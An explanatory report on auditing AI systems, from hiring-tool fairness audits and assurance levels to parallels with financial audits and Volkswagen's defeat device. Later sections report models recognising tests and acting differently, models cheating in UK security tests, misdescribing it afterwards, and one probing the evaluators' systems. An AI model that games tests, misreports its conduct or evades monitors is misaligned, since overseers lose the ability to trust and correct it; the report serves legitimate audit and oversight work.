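| What the auditor can conclude | The current version met the limit for these applicants | The current version is below the limit, although the vendor tests every version |
| What the evidence does not support | That next month's version will meet the limit | That the vendor's tests would reveal this kind of unfairness |

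The employer could reasonably use tool A until its next update, but should not use tool B until the vendor fixes it. An auditor who averaged the findings would give both tools the same middling score.

Combining the audits also changes how much testing the auditor must do. If vendor A starts testing its updates properly, the auditor can rely on that control, as in the audit risk model. The auditor might then rerun three or four of the vendor's tests a year instead of carrying out all 12. With tool B, the auditor has learned not to rely on the vendor's tests for this harm, however carefully the staff run them.

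### Auditing the provider, the model and the application

Both vendors may have built their tools on a language model from a third company. That company cannot foresee everything its customers will do with the model, and the vendors cannot see how it trained the model. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, therefore proposed three connected audits:

| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access needed | A question about the hiring tool |
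|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The model provider's procedures, responsibilities and development records | Documents, staff, premises and training data | Did the provider tell customers which uses it had ruled out? |
| Model | The model's abilities and weaknesses before release | The model and its training data | Does the model misread CVs with unusual layouts? |
| Application | The purpose and effects of a product built on the model | Often only queries and public information | Does the tool select men and women at similar rates? |

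The governance audit examines the organisation's processes, while the model and application audits examine the technology. A model auditor does not know how customers will use the model, so Mökander and colleagues suggest measuring properties that affect many uses, such as performance, robustness, truthfulness and how easily someone could extract private training data. They leave most questions about discrimination to the application audit, because what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the setting and the country.

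In the application audit, the auditor first checks that the product's purpose is legal and that the model's provider allows it. The auditor then examines the product's effects on people, before launch and while it is in use.

Each auditor needs the others' results. Suppose the model auditor finds that the model often misreads dates in scanned documents. The application auditor would then check whether the hiring tool's vendor had allowed for this, for instance by asking applicants to type in their employment dates. If the logs later show that the tool invents career gaps for people who send scans, the vendor should pass those logs to the provider. At the next governance audit, the auditor could check the provider's records to see whether anybody acted on them.

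One objection is that the application audit should be enough, since people are harmed by products and not by models in isolation. Mökander and colleagues reply that some risks, such as those from badly chosen training data, are easier to deal with earlier. They are right, and correcting a fault once in the model is also cheaper than having hundreds of vendors work around it.

Their scheme is weaker on vendors. They considered governance audits for companies that build on other companies' models, as Tool A's vendor does, but thought there were too many such companies for this to be practical. An application auditor would check whether the vendor had a plan for monitoring the tool, and so might notice the missing tests, but would not examine the company as thoroughly as a governance auditor would.

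Mökander and colleagues admit several other limits:

- Auditors lack good measures for ideas such as truthfulness. A model can do well on a benchmark of 817 questions from 38 fields and still give false answers in a specialised field.
- The proposal does not settle who should carry out the audits. The options include private firms, government agencies and non-profit organisations.
- Auditors need close cooperation from the provider, which raises reasonable doubts about their independence.
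- Some harms need a political response. If a model works well and puts translators out of work, there may be no fault for an auditor to find.
- Governance audits suit an industry with few providers. They would become harder to organise if many more companies could afford to train such models.

The proposal draws on 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, but its developers did not try it on a real company. It shows how the audits could fit together but does not establish that three sets of auditors would share their findings in time to be useful.

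### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants use standard wording to tell readers how much evidence supports a conclusion. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the IAASB standard, describes two levels of assurance. A clean opinion on company accounts provides reasonable assurance. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion. The result must still be "meaningful", that is, likely to raise readers' confidence by clearly more than a trivial amount.

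ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* gives sample wording for reports at both levels. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner states a positive opinion, such as that a claim is "reasonably stated", while with limited assurance they report only that "nothing came to our attention" to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

The threshold for a material error is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, but for limited assurance the practitioner does fewer tests or uses smaller samples. Suppose an employer claims that a recruiter reviews every rejection by its hiring tool, but recruiters skip 5% of them. A practitioner who checks 20 random rejections has a 36% chance of finding no skipped reviews. With 60 rejections, the chance is about 5%.

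A practitioner can therefore report that "nothing came to our attention" after very different amounts of work. An accountant reviewing a company's half-year accounts may only need to question managers and compare the figures with last year's, because the same accountant recently audited the full accounts and knows the company's controls. ICAEW contrasts this with a carbon footprint that one employee has calculated on a spreadsheet. The practitioner may have no earlier audit or established pattern to compare it with.

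A first audit of an AI system is much closer to the carbon footprint case. Limited assurance about a chatbot may be worth far less than limited assurance about half-year accounts, even if the two reports are worded identically. ICAEW recommends that practitioners describe their work in plain English, which an AI auditor could do by stating how many tests it ran, which records it examined and which requests the company refused.

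If there is too little evidence even for limited assurance, and a qualified conclusion would not be enough to warn readers, the standard requires the auditor to issue a disclaimer or, where the law allows, withdraw.

### Why audit the whole company?

An auditor can be right about a model and still mislead people about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning that the auditor has treated one part as if it represented the whole. They describe four ways it can happen at a frontier developer:

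- **The auditor examines the wrong system.** The public chatbot has good safeguards, but an internal version has more permissions and fewer restrictions.
- **The system changes around the model.** The model stays the same, but the developer loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool.
- **Safe parts combine badly.** A model refuses a harmful request in one conversation, but completes it when other software splits the work into small steps.
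- **Security is strong in the wrong place.** The developer protects its public service well but stores the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could copy them and bypass the safeguards.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to relate every conclusion to the company as a whole, even when an audit focuses on one system. Some evaluators support this view. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let embedded evaluators assess training, deployment, oversight and safeguards as well as the AI systems.

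Examining the whole company takes longer and requires more trust from the developer, and it is not always necessary. An employer does not need to audit the vendor's data centres to learn whether tool A favours men. But a government that wants to know whether a developer could lose control of its most capable model needs to know about models the developer has never released.

### Four AI Assurance Levels

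Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, in January 2026. At higher levels the auditor sees more, takes less on trust and covers more of the company:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Scope | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions, some documents and a few interviews | Most of what the company says | One system and the decisions about it | Cannot detect deliberate concealment |
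| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, with some model internals, safety documents, decision records and interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | One or more systems, and company practices more broadly | Can expose selective reporting of test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to models, training data and relevant internal messages | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | By default, everything the company does | Can expose most concealment, including large secret training runs |
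| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little | Everything, including the computing hardware | Can expose even fairly small secret training runs |

The auditor's conclusions also change with the assurance level. After a few weeks at AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, an auditor might repeat the company's own tests and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, an auditor could report that the company had carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

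Deception is the main reason for the upper levels. *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. More tests of the same kind would have produced more false passes. An AI developer could similarly give the auditor a safer model than the one its customers use. At AAL-2, the auditor would check for this by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers.

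It is harder to establish that the company has no other models. One method is to account for its computing power. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, and the auditor can explain 97% of their use over a year. The remaining 3% comes to about 26 million chip-hours, enough for a hidden training run of:

26.3 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations

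The auditor could rule out a secret run above 10²⁶ calculations, the size used in the Illinois Act. If the unexplained share were 10%, the auditor could not rule this out, because a secret run could be as large as 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations. Even the first conclusion fails if the developer has rented more chips elsewhere without telling anyone.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and counted an outside review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

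METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as extensive private evidence, but AAL-2 calls for a broader look at the company's practices. It suggests that a developer will grant deep access for one question, but is weaker evidence that AAL-2 audits have become routine.

AAL-4 borrows from arms control. It would include several audit teams with no shared dependencies, checks for tampered chips, and rewards for employees who report hidden computing power. It is meant for cases such as the United States and China checking each other's compliance with an AI safety agreement, and few chatbot customers need that level of proof.

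The levels also combine the strength of the evidence with the breadth of the subject, which accountants keep separate. An accountant can give reasonable assurance about a single figure. An AI auditor might likewise have overwhelming evidence for one narrow claim, such as where a developer stores a model's weights, but no AAL fits that case well. A report should therefore state the strength of evidence for each conclusion as well as the overall level.

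### When a conclusion goes out of date

The auditor's finding that tool A met the limit could become wrong if the vendor replaces the model, raises the cut-off score or rewrites the instructions. It could also become wrong if the software stays the same but the employer stops using it for call-centre staff and starts using it for engineers, whose CVs look quite different.

Auditors can protect readers by attaching validity conditions, which specify what has to stay the same for the conclusion to hold. For tool A, the auditor might write:

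> This conclusion applies to version 4.2, with the cut-off and instructions used in March, for call-centre applicants in Britain. It lapses after 12 months, or sooner if the vendor or employer changes any of these.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live" certificates that drop to a lower level or come up for review when such a condition fails. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. If correcting a spelling mistake on the results screen cancels the certificate, the auditor will waste time on trivial reviews. If only a new model cancels it, the vendor could change the cut-off and keep the certificate. Accountants set thresholds for material errors in a company's profit, but auditors of AI systems have no agreed equivalent.

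How often to check something depends on how quickly it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, every year or half-year. A new release, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fast, such as the system's settings and its answers to users.

This last part is continuous auditing, an idea that accountants developed in the 1980s. Mökander reports that Minkkinen and colleagues define it for AI as a nearly real-time electronic support system for auditors that continuously and automatically checks an AI system against relevant norms and standards. The software collects the evidence and flags exceptions, and a person decides what they mean. An annual audit, by contrast, shows the system's state at only one point in time.

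For the hiring tool, the software might calculate the impact ratio every month and alert the auditor if it fell below 0.8. Suppose the true ratio is a steady 0.9, with selection rates of 30% for men and 27% for women, and the tool screens 500 of each a month. Chance alone would push the monthly ratio below 0.8 about 12% of the time. Over a year, the auditor would have nearly an 80% chance of at least one false alarm. Combining several months of data would reduce false alarms but delay the discovery of a real problem. The auditor might do better to treat a monthly alert as a reason to run a paired test, not as a finding.

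The monitoring software can fail as well. If the vendor changes the format of its records, the software might stop reading rejections and report no problems. The auditor can check for this by occasionally feeding the software records with a known fault and seeing whether it raises an alarm.

*AuditMAI* (2024) argues that it is unclear how to audit AI systems continuously, because clear standards, requirements and tools are lacking. This is a bigger obstacle for some criteria than for others. Software can recalculate an impact ratio every night, but it cannot easily detect whether engineers feel able to report a problem, so somebody still has to talk to them.

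### The cost of assurance, and how people may misread it

Brundage and colleagues estimate what audits would cost, but describe their figures as highly uncertain. An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 might cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for the largest developers but could be a serious burden for a start-up.

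Short audits also become expensive if the developer needs many. A company that released ten systems in a year and bought a separate AAL-1 audit for each would pay $3 million to $6 million. On these estimates, continuous access might cost about the same, and it would cover internal systems that the ten audits could miss. Automation could make later audits cheaper, although auditors may spend the savings on more testing as the risks grow.

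A developer that pays for a high AAL will probably want to advertise it, and customers may mistake it for a safety grade. The AAL describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

For example, suppose an AAL-3 auditor has proved that developer X protects its model weights poorly, while an AAL-1 auditor has spent three weeks on developer Y and found nothing wrong. A customer then has a strong reason to avoid X and only a weak reason to trust Y, but one who takes the higher level as a better grade would choose X.

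Publication could make the confusion worse. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix faults before the auditor publishes. If most published AAL-3 reports are favourable as a result, customers will come to assume that a high level means a safe company, and the first unfavourable report will badly mislead them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that badly designed outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

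The people promoting the levels have an interest in their success. Miles Brundage founded and runs AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes audits of frontier AI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says the institute is not trying to become the auditor itself, though it plans pilot audits. This conflict of interest is milder than that of an auditor paid by the developer it audits, but it is a reason for other organisations to test whether readers understand the labels.

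A simple precaution would be to forbid companies from advertising the level without the conclusion. Developer X would then have to write "AAL-3: auditors found the protection of model weights inadequate", and customers would be unlikely to mistake the level for a recommendation.

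## Where the comparison with financial and safety audits holds and where it fails

Controls, materiality and levels of assurance come from older kinds of auditing. Mökander recommends borrowing from those fields but warns that the analogy with financial auditing "only goes so far", because reasoning by analogy can bring in assumptions that do not fit.

### Features that carry over

Audits are useful because outsiders cannot check important claims for themselves. Shareholders cannot inspect a company's warehouse, for example, and a chatbot's customers cannot read its developer's incident records. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms, so confidentiality alone does not make AI a special case. However, anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, which shareholders cannot do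 with a balance sheet. The comparison is therefore closest for unreleased models and internal records.

Managers have reasons to misrepresent the facts in both financial and AI audits. The PCAOB lists declining business conditions and a shortage of capital among the pressures that can lead managers to manipulate accounts. A developer that is falling behind a rival has a similar reason to overstate its model's safety. But it is harder to predict which way an AI developer will distort the facts. A company seeking investors usually wants to overstate its profits, whereas an AI developer might exaggerate a model's abilities to customers and understate them to regulators.

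Auditors can sample an AI company's controls much as they sample payment approvals. But some of these controls are software, which fails differently from people. A tired manager occasionally misses a bad payment, but a program that screens a chatbot's answers might miss every harmful answer in Welsh. If one answer in 1,000 is in Welsh, a random sample of 60 answers has only a 6% chance of including any Welsh.

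Auditors in every field need institutions to protect their independence. Mökander draws the lesson from safety auditing that "no audit is stronger than the institutions backing it", and the experience of Enron and Gujarat supports him. Frontier AI has the added difficulty of a small market. An auditor with 200 clients can risk losing one, but if only five developers buy frontier audits, an auditor that offends one loses a fifth of the market. It therefore matters even more here than in accounting that outsiders fund the audits and assign the auditors.

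### Ledgers and prompts

A ledger has a fixed number of entries, so an auditor can draw a sample and use it to estimate the total error in the ledger. But nobody can list everything a user might type into a chatbot. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰⁰ strings of 50 words, though nearly all of them are nonsense.

An auditor can sample an AI system's logs much as a financial auditor samples a ledger, because both are finite lists. The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population, so a random 1,000 of last month's conversations would be about as informative whether the logs held a million or a billion. But the AI auditor also wants to know about next month, when a malicious user may type something nobody has typed before, whereas a financial auditor sampling last year's invoices does not have to predict next year's forgeries.

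It can also be hard to say which outputs are wrong. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examines sampling for the EU's audits of online platforms. An accountant can compare an invoice with a delivery note, but competent reviewers may disagree about whether a post breaks the law. The time of sampling also matters, because posts sampled after moderation show what users see but leave out everything the platform has removed. An auditor who used only those posts could not tell whether moderators had deleted lawful ones.

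### Changing systems and missing yardsticks

A vendor may replace its AI model before the auditor finishes the report, but financial and safety audits also have to deal with change. Accounts describe a period that has ended, yet investors use them to judge next year's prospects, and safety auditors work in plants that change every week. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets detailed rules for platform audits, makes each audit start where the last one ended and requires samples to reflect changes to the service in between. An auditor who follows these rules can report on a company's record over a year, even if the company no longer uses any of the versions it ran that year.

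Accounting also has settled criteria, but Krywko reported in September 2026 that no standard existed for a rigorous audit of the most powerful AI models. AI auditors may still develop one.

The lack of a common unit may last longer. Accountants measure errors in money, so they can add a $20,000 error in inventory to a $30,000 error in receivables and compare the total with one materiality threshold. AI auditors have no common unit for adding a two-point gap in hiring rates to a leaked medical record. The Commission's rules deal with this by having the auditor set a separate threshold for each of the platform's duties, in words where numbers do not fit.

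Safety engineers often know how frequently pumps and alarms fail. Evidence about AI risks is patchier, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. The evidence is robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but for risks from abilities that models may gain in future, researchers depend on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

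Engineers also combine the rates of smaller failures to estimate the risk of disasters that have hardly ever happened. If a plant has a gas leak once in 10 years, its alarm fails one time in 50, and escaped gas ignites one time in 10, they would expect an explosion about once in 5,000 years. AI auditors could break a catastrophe into steps in the same way. But the calculation assumes that the failures are independent. This may not hold for AI, because an agent that has got round its restrictions might also switch off the alarm, which a leaking pipe cannot do.

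### The audit risk model applied to AI

Financial auditors multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to get audit risk. The Commission's rules apply the same three terms to platforms and their algorithms. They also extend the definition of a misstatement to include an error in the testing environment that a platform gives its auditor. The rules require an analysis of the three risks but don't require numerical estimates, which is sensible because auditors can estimate the risks for only some systems.

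The hiring tool is one of the easier cases. Suppose a regulator has tested 200 similar tools before their vendors made any checks, and 40 had an impact ratio of 0.7. That puts inherent risk at 0.2. The auditor then slips 20 faulty versions into the vendor's release process, and the vendor's tests catch 15, so control risk is roughly 0.25. Finally the auditor runs the tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and will pass it if the measured ratio is at least 0.8. If the tool selects 30% of men and its true ratio is 0.7, it has about a 4% chance of passing by luck:

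AR = 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.002

The auditor would have about one chance in 500 of passing a tool with that fault. Smaller faults are harder to catch. If the true ratio were 0.78, detection risk would be about 37%.

Now suppose the auditor wants to know whether a frontier model would secretly sabotage its developer's work:

| Term | What the auditor could do | Why the estimate is weak |
|---|---|---|
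| Inherent risk | Ask experts, and study earlier models | No large group of comparable models has known outcomes |
| Control risk | Stage acts of sabotage and count how many the developer's monitoring catches | The staged acts are only those that people thought of |
| Detection risk | Run many tests and apply the rule of three | The model may behave differently when tested |

More testing does not necessarily solve the last problem. Suppose a faulty model has a 20% chance of recognising the whole set of tests and behaving well throughout. If it does not recognise them, it has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Then:

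DR = 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24

The auditor could run enough tests to cut the 5% almost to zero, but detection risk would still be at least 20%. If the model instead recognised a random fifth of the tests, the auditor could make up for it by running 25% more. So it matters a great deal whether a model recognises tests at random or every test of a certain kind.

If inherent risk could be from 1% to 50%, control risk from 5% to 50%, and detection risk from 24% to 100%, audit risk could be from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 4. That range is too wide for any auditor to base an opinion on. Auditors can still use the formula to find which term most needs better evidence.

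### Models that react to being tested

An AI model can behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test or identifies the tester. The stock in a warehouse does not change because an accountant has announced a stocktaking, though the manager may tidy the building first.

In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published a study for the non-profit lab Transluce in which they gave two Claude models the same tasks and changed only the user's identity. The 280 identities were split equally among well-known AI figures, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The models had to choose what to do in ethical dilemmas, estimate their chances of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline requests.

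The models' confidence that they would act as they had said was 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. Their estimated chance of solving a hard problem was 1.5 points lower, and their grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. The effects were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, and the share of trials in which the model reasoned before answering rose by 25 points.

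The researchers then tried Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and in 16 the fall was statistically significant. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so 64% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 30%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3% of the time, although their behaviour still changed. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%.

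A shift of one or two points would not overturn most audits, and the models refused the well-known figures about as often as anyone else. Zhong and colleagues also measured mainly what models said in reply to fixed prompts, not how they performed in critical work. The study is more important as a warning about test design, because testers often invent names and companies and so can miss behaviour that appears only with real ones. They also cannot apply a standard correction, because a different researcher's name had the largest effect on another model, GLM-5.2.

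Models can also recognise a test from its content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied "I think you're testing me" during a test of whether it would simply agree with a user's political views (Fortune, 2025). The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research scored three models in 2026 on how often they recognised a test and adjusted their answers. Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. Auditors should not use a single score like this to correct a safety result, because *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring test recognition in open models and found that the results were only weakly correlated.

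Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks with simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. If a model with those rates mentioned a possible test in one run in five, its measured rate would be 36% instead of 39%, an understatement of three points. But some of the difference may come from the tasks, since an obviously dangerous task could both arouse suspicion and discourage the unsafe act. Suspecting a test can also lead a model to act unsafely. In one run, a model's reasoning included the guess that it was being tested and that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and it then poured the liquid.

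Experiments also give mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that thoughts about being tested had little effect on open models' behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found that such thoughts made models less likely to take covert actions. If they are right, some of the improvement developers measure after safety training may come from models getting better at recognising tests.

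Tests can overstate a model's safety if it behaves well only when tested, and its capability if it cheats. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computers, within set rules. Every model tried to break the rules in some of its runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, across 475 runs each. When the testers asked about these attempts afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time.

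One of the tests was accidentally impossible to solve. A model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Financial auditors have to watch for dishonest managers, but the accounts they examine can't try to break into their systems as this model did.

### What regulators changed after Volkswagen

Car regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved better when it was being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking emissions standards, and the company admitted it had installed a "defeat device" in 11 million diesel vehicles. This software turned on the controls for nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, only during laboratory tests.

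The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) describes the main changes in Europe:

- Manufacturers have to test new models on real roads as well as in the laboratory.
- National authorities have to check cars that are already in use.
- The European Commission can test cars itself, withdraw approvals and impose penalties.
- Independent third parties can carry out tests, though the cost may deter them.

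The road tests significantly reduced nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars. But the EU at first allowed 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road, more than twice the laboratory limit of 80. Manufacturers could also tune their cars to the road test's conditions, so the Court suggested checking some cars outside them.

The Commission's own scientists had reported in 2011 that cars emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, a gap they could see without knowing about the defeat device. An AI auditor could similarly compare a model's error rate in tests with its error rate in a sample of real conversations. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen". His objection is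 strongest for rare disasters. A car pollutes on every kilometre, so a short drive is informative, but a random sample of conversations could miss something catastrophic that a model might do only once.

Responsibility is also harder to trace in AI systems. People at Volkswagen put the defeat device into the cars, so investigators could look for the code and question those involved. Zhong and colleagues think the changes they measured were almost certainly an unintended result of training. An AI auditor might find a large gap between a system's behaviour in tests and in real use, but no line of code that caused it and no one who intended it. A duty to measure and report the gap would cover such a case, while a ban on defeat devices would not.

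### Can anyone audit AI at all?

Sceptics can argue that people who call these examinations audits are borrowing the prestige of accounting without its methods. Nobody can fully explain how a large model produces its answers, its possible inputs are endless, and its next version may arrive before the audit report. Verma and colleagues add that AI auditors lack the established tools and measures of other fields, and that developers often treat documentation as optional.

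One reply is that auditors in older fields also deal with complex, changing systems. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) cites finance, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and environmental regulation as fields that monitor systems continuously and assess them against changing standards. A safety auditor can find that a refinery's relief valves lack documentation without understanding every chemical reaction in the plant.

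Michael Power, the critic of audit rituals, offers another reply. Verma and colleagues quote his description of auditing as "an active process of making things auditable". Companies keep ledgers, receipts and approval records partly because laws and auditors require them. Governments could likewise make AI developers keep old versions of their models, record where training data came from and log important decisions.

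This would help where records are missing, as they were when the AstraZeneca auditors asked about a partner's training data. It would not help much where the science is missing, because records cannot show how a model will behave when it does not detect that it is being tested. Drug regulators are in a better position because they can run controlled trials and count what happens to patients.

AI systems can therefore be audited, but only in some respects. An auditor can measure a model's effect on hiring and check whether its developer reviewed it before release, but has no reliable way to establish that the model would never deceive its users. Financial auditors do not promise to find every fraud either, but they have much better grounds for deciding when they have looked hard enough.

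### Which older field to copy

The best model depends on what the auditor wants to find out:

| Question for the AI auditor | Best older model | What to borrow | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer keep its published promises? | Financial audits | Tests of controls and a conclusion on each claim | A common unit for adding up faults |
| Does a hiring tool treat similar applicants alike? | Field experiments on discrimination | Paired applications and random assignment | Agreement on which measure of fairness should count |
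| Does the product behave in use as it did in tests? | Checks on car emissions | Tests in real conditions and of products already sold | Routine access to real conversations that protects users' privacy |
| Can the developer prevent a catastrophe? | Safety cases and safety audits | A written argument that outsiders can attack | Failure rates, and tests the model cannot recognise |

Financial auditing is also the best source of rules for the auditors themselves, because it has the longest experience with clients who choose and pay their own auditors.

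The Illinois Act mostly follows the financial model, since its auditors check whether a developer did what its framework promised. This is a reasonable start, because auditors know how to do this work. But the dangers the Act covers are more like a refinery explosion than a false balance sheet, and a refinery can follow its written procedures and still explode. If Illinois also required a safety case, the developer would have to argue that its procedures were good enough, and the auditor could challenge that argument.
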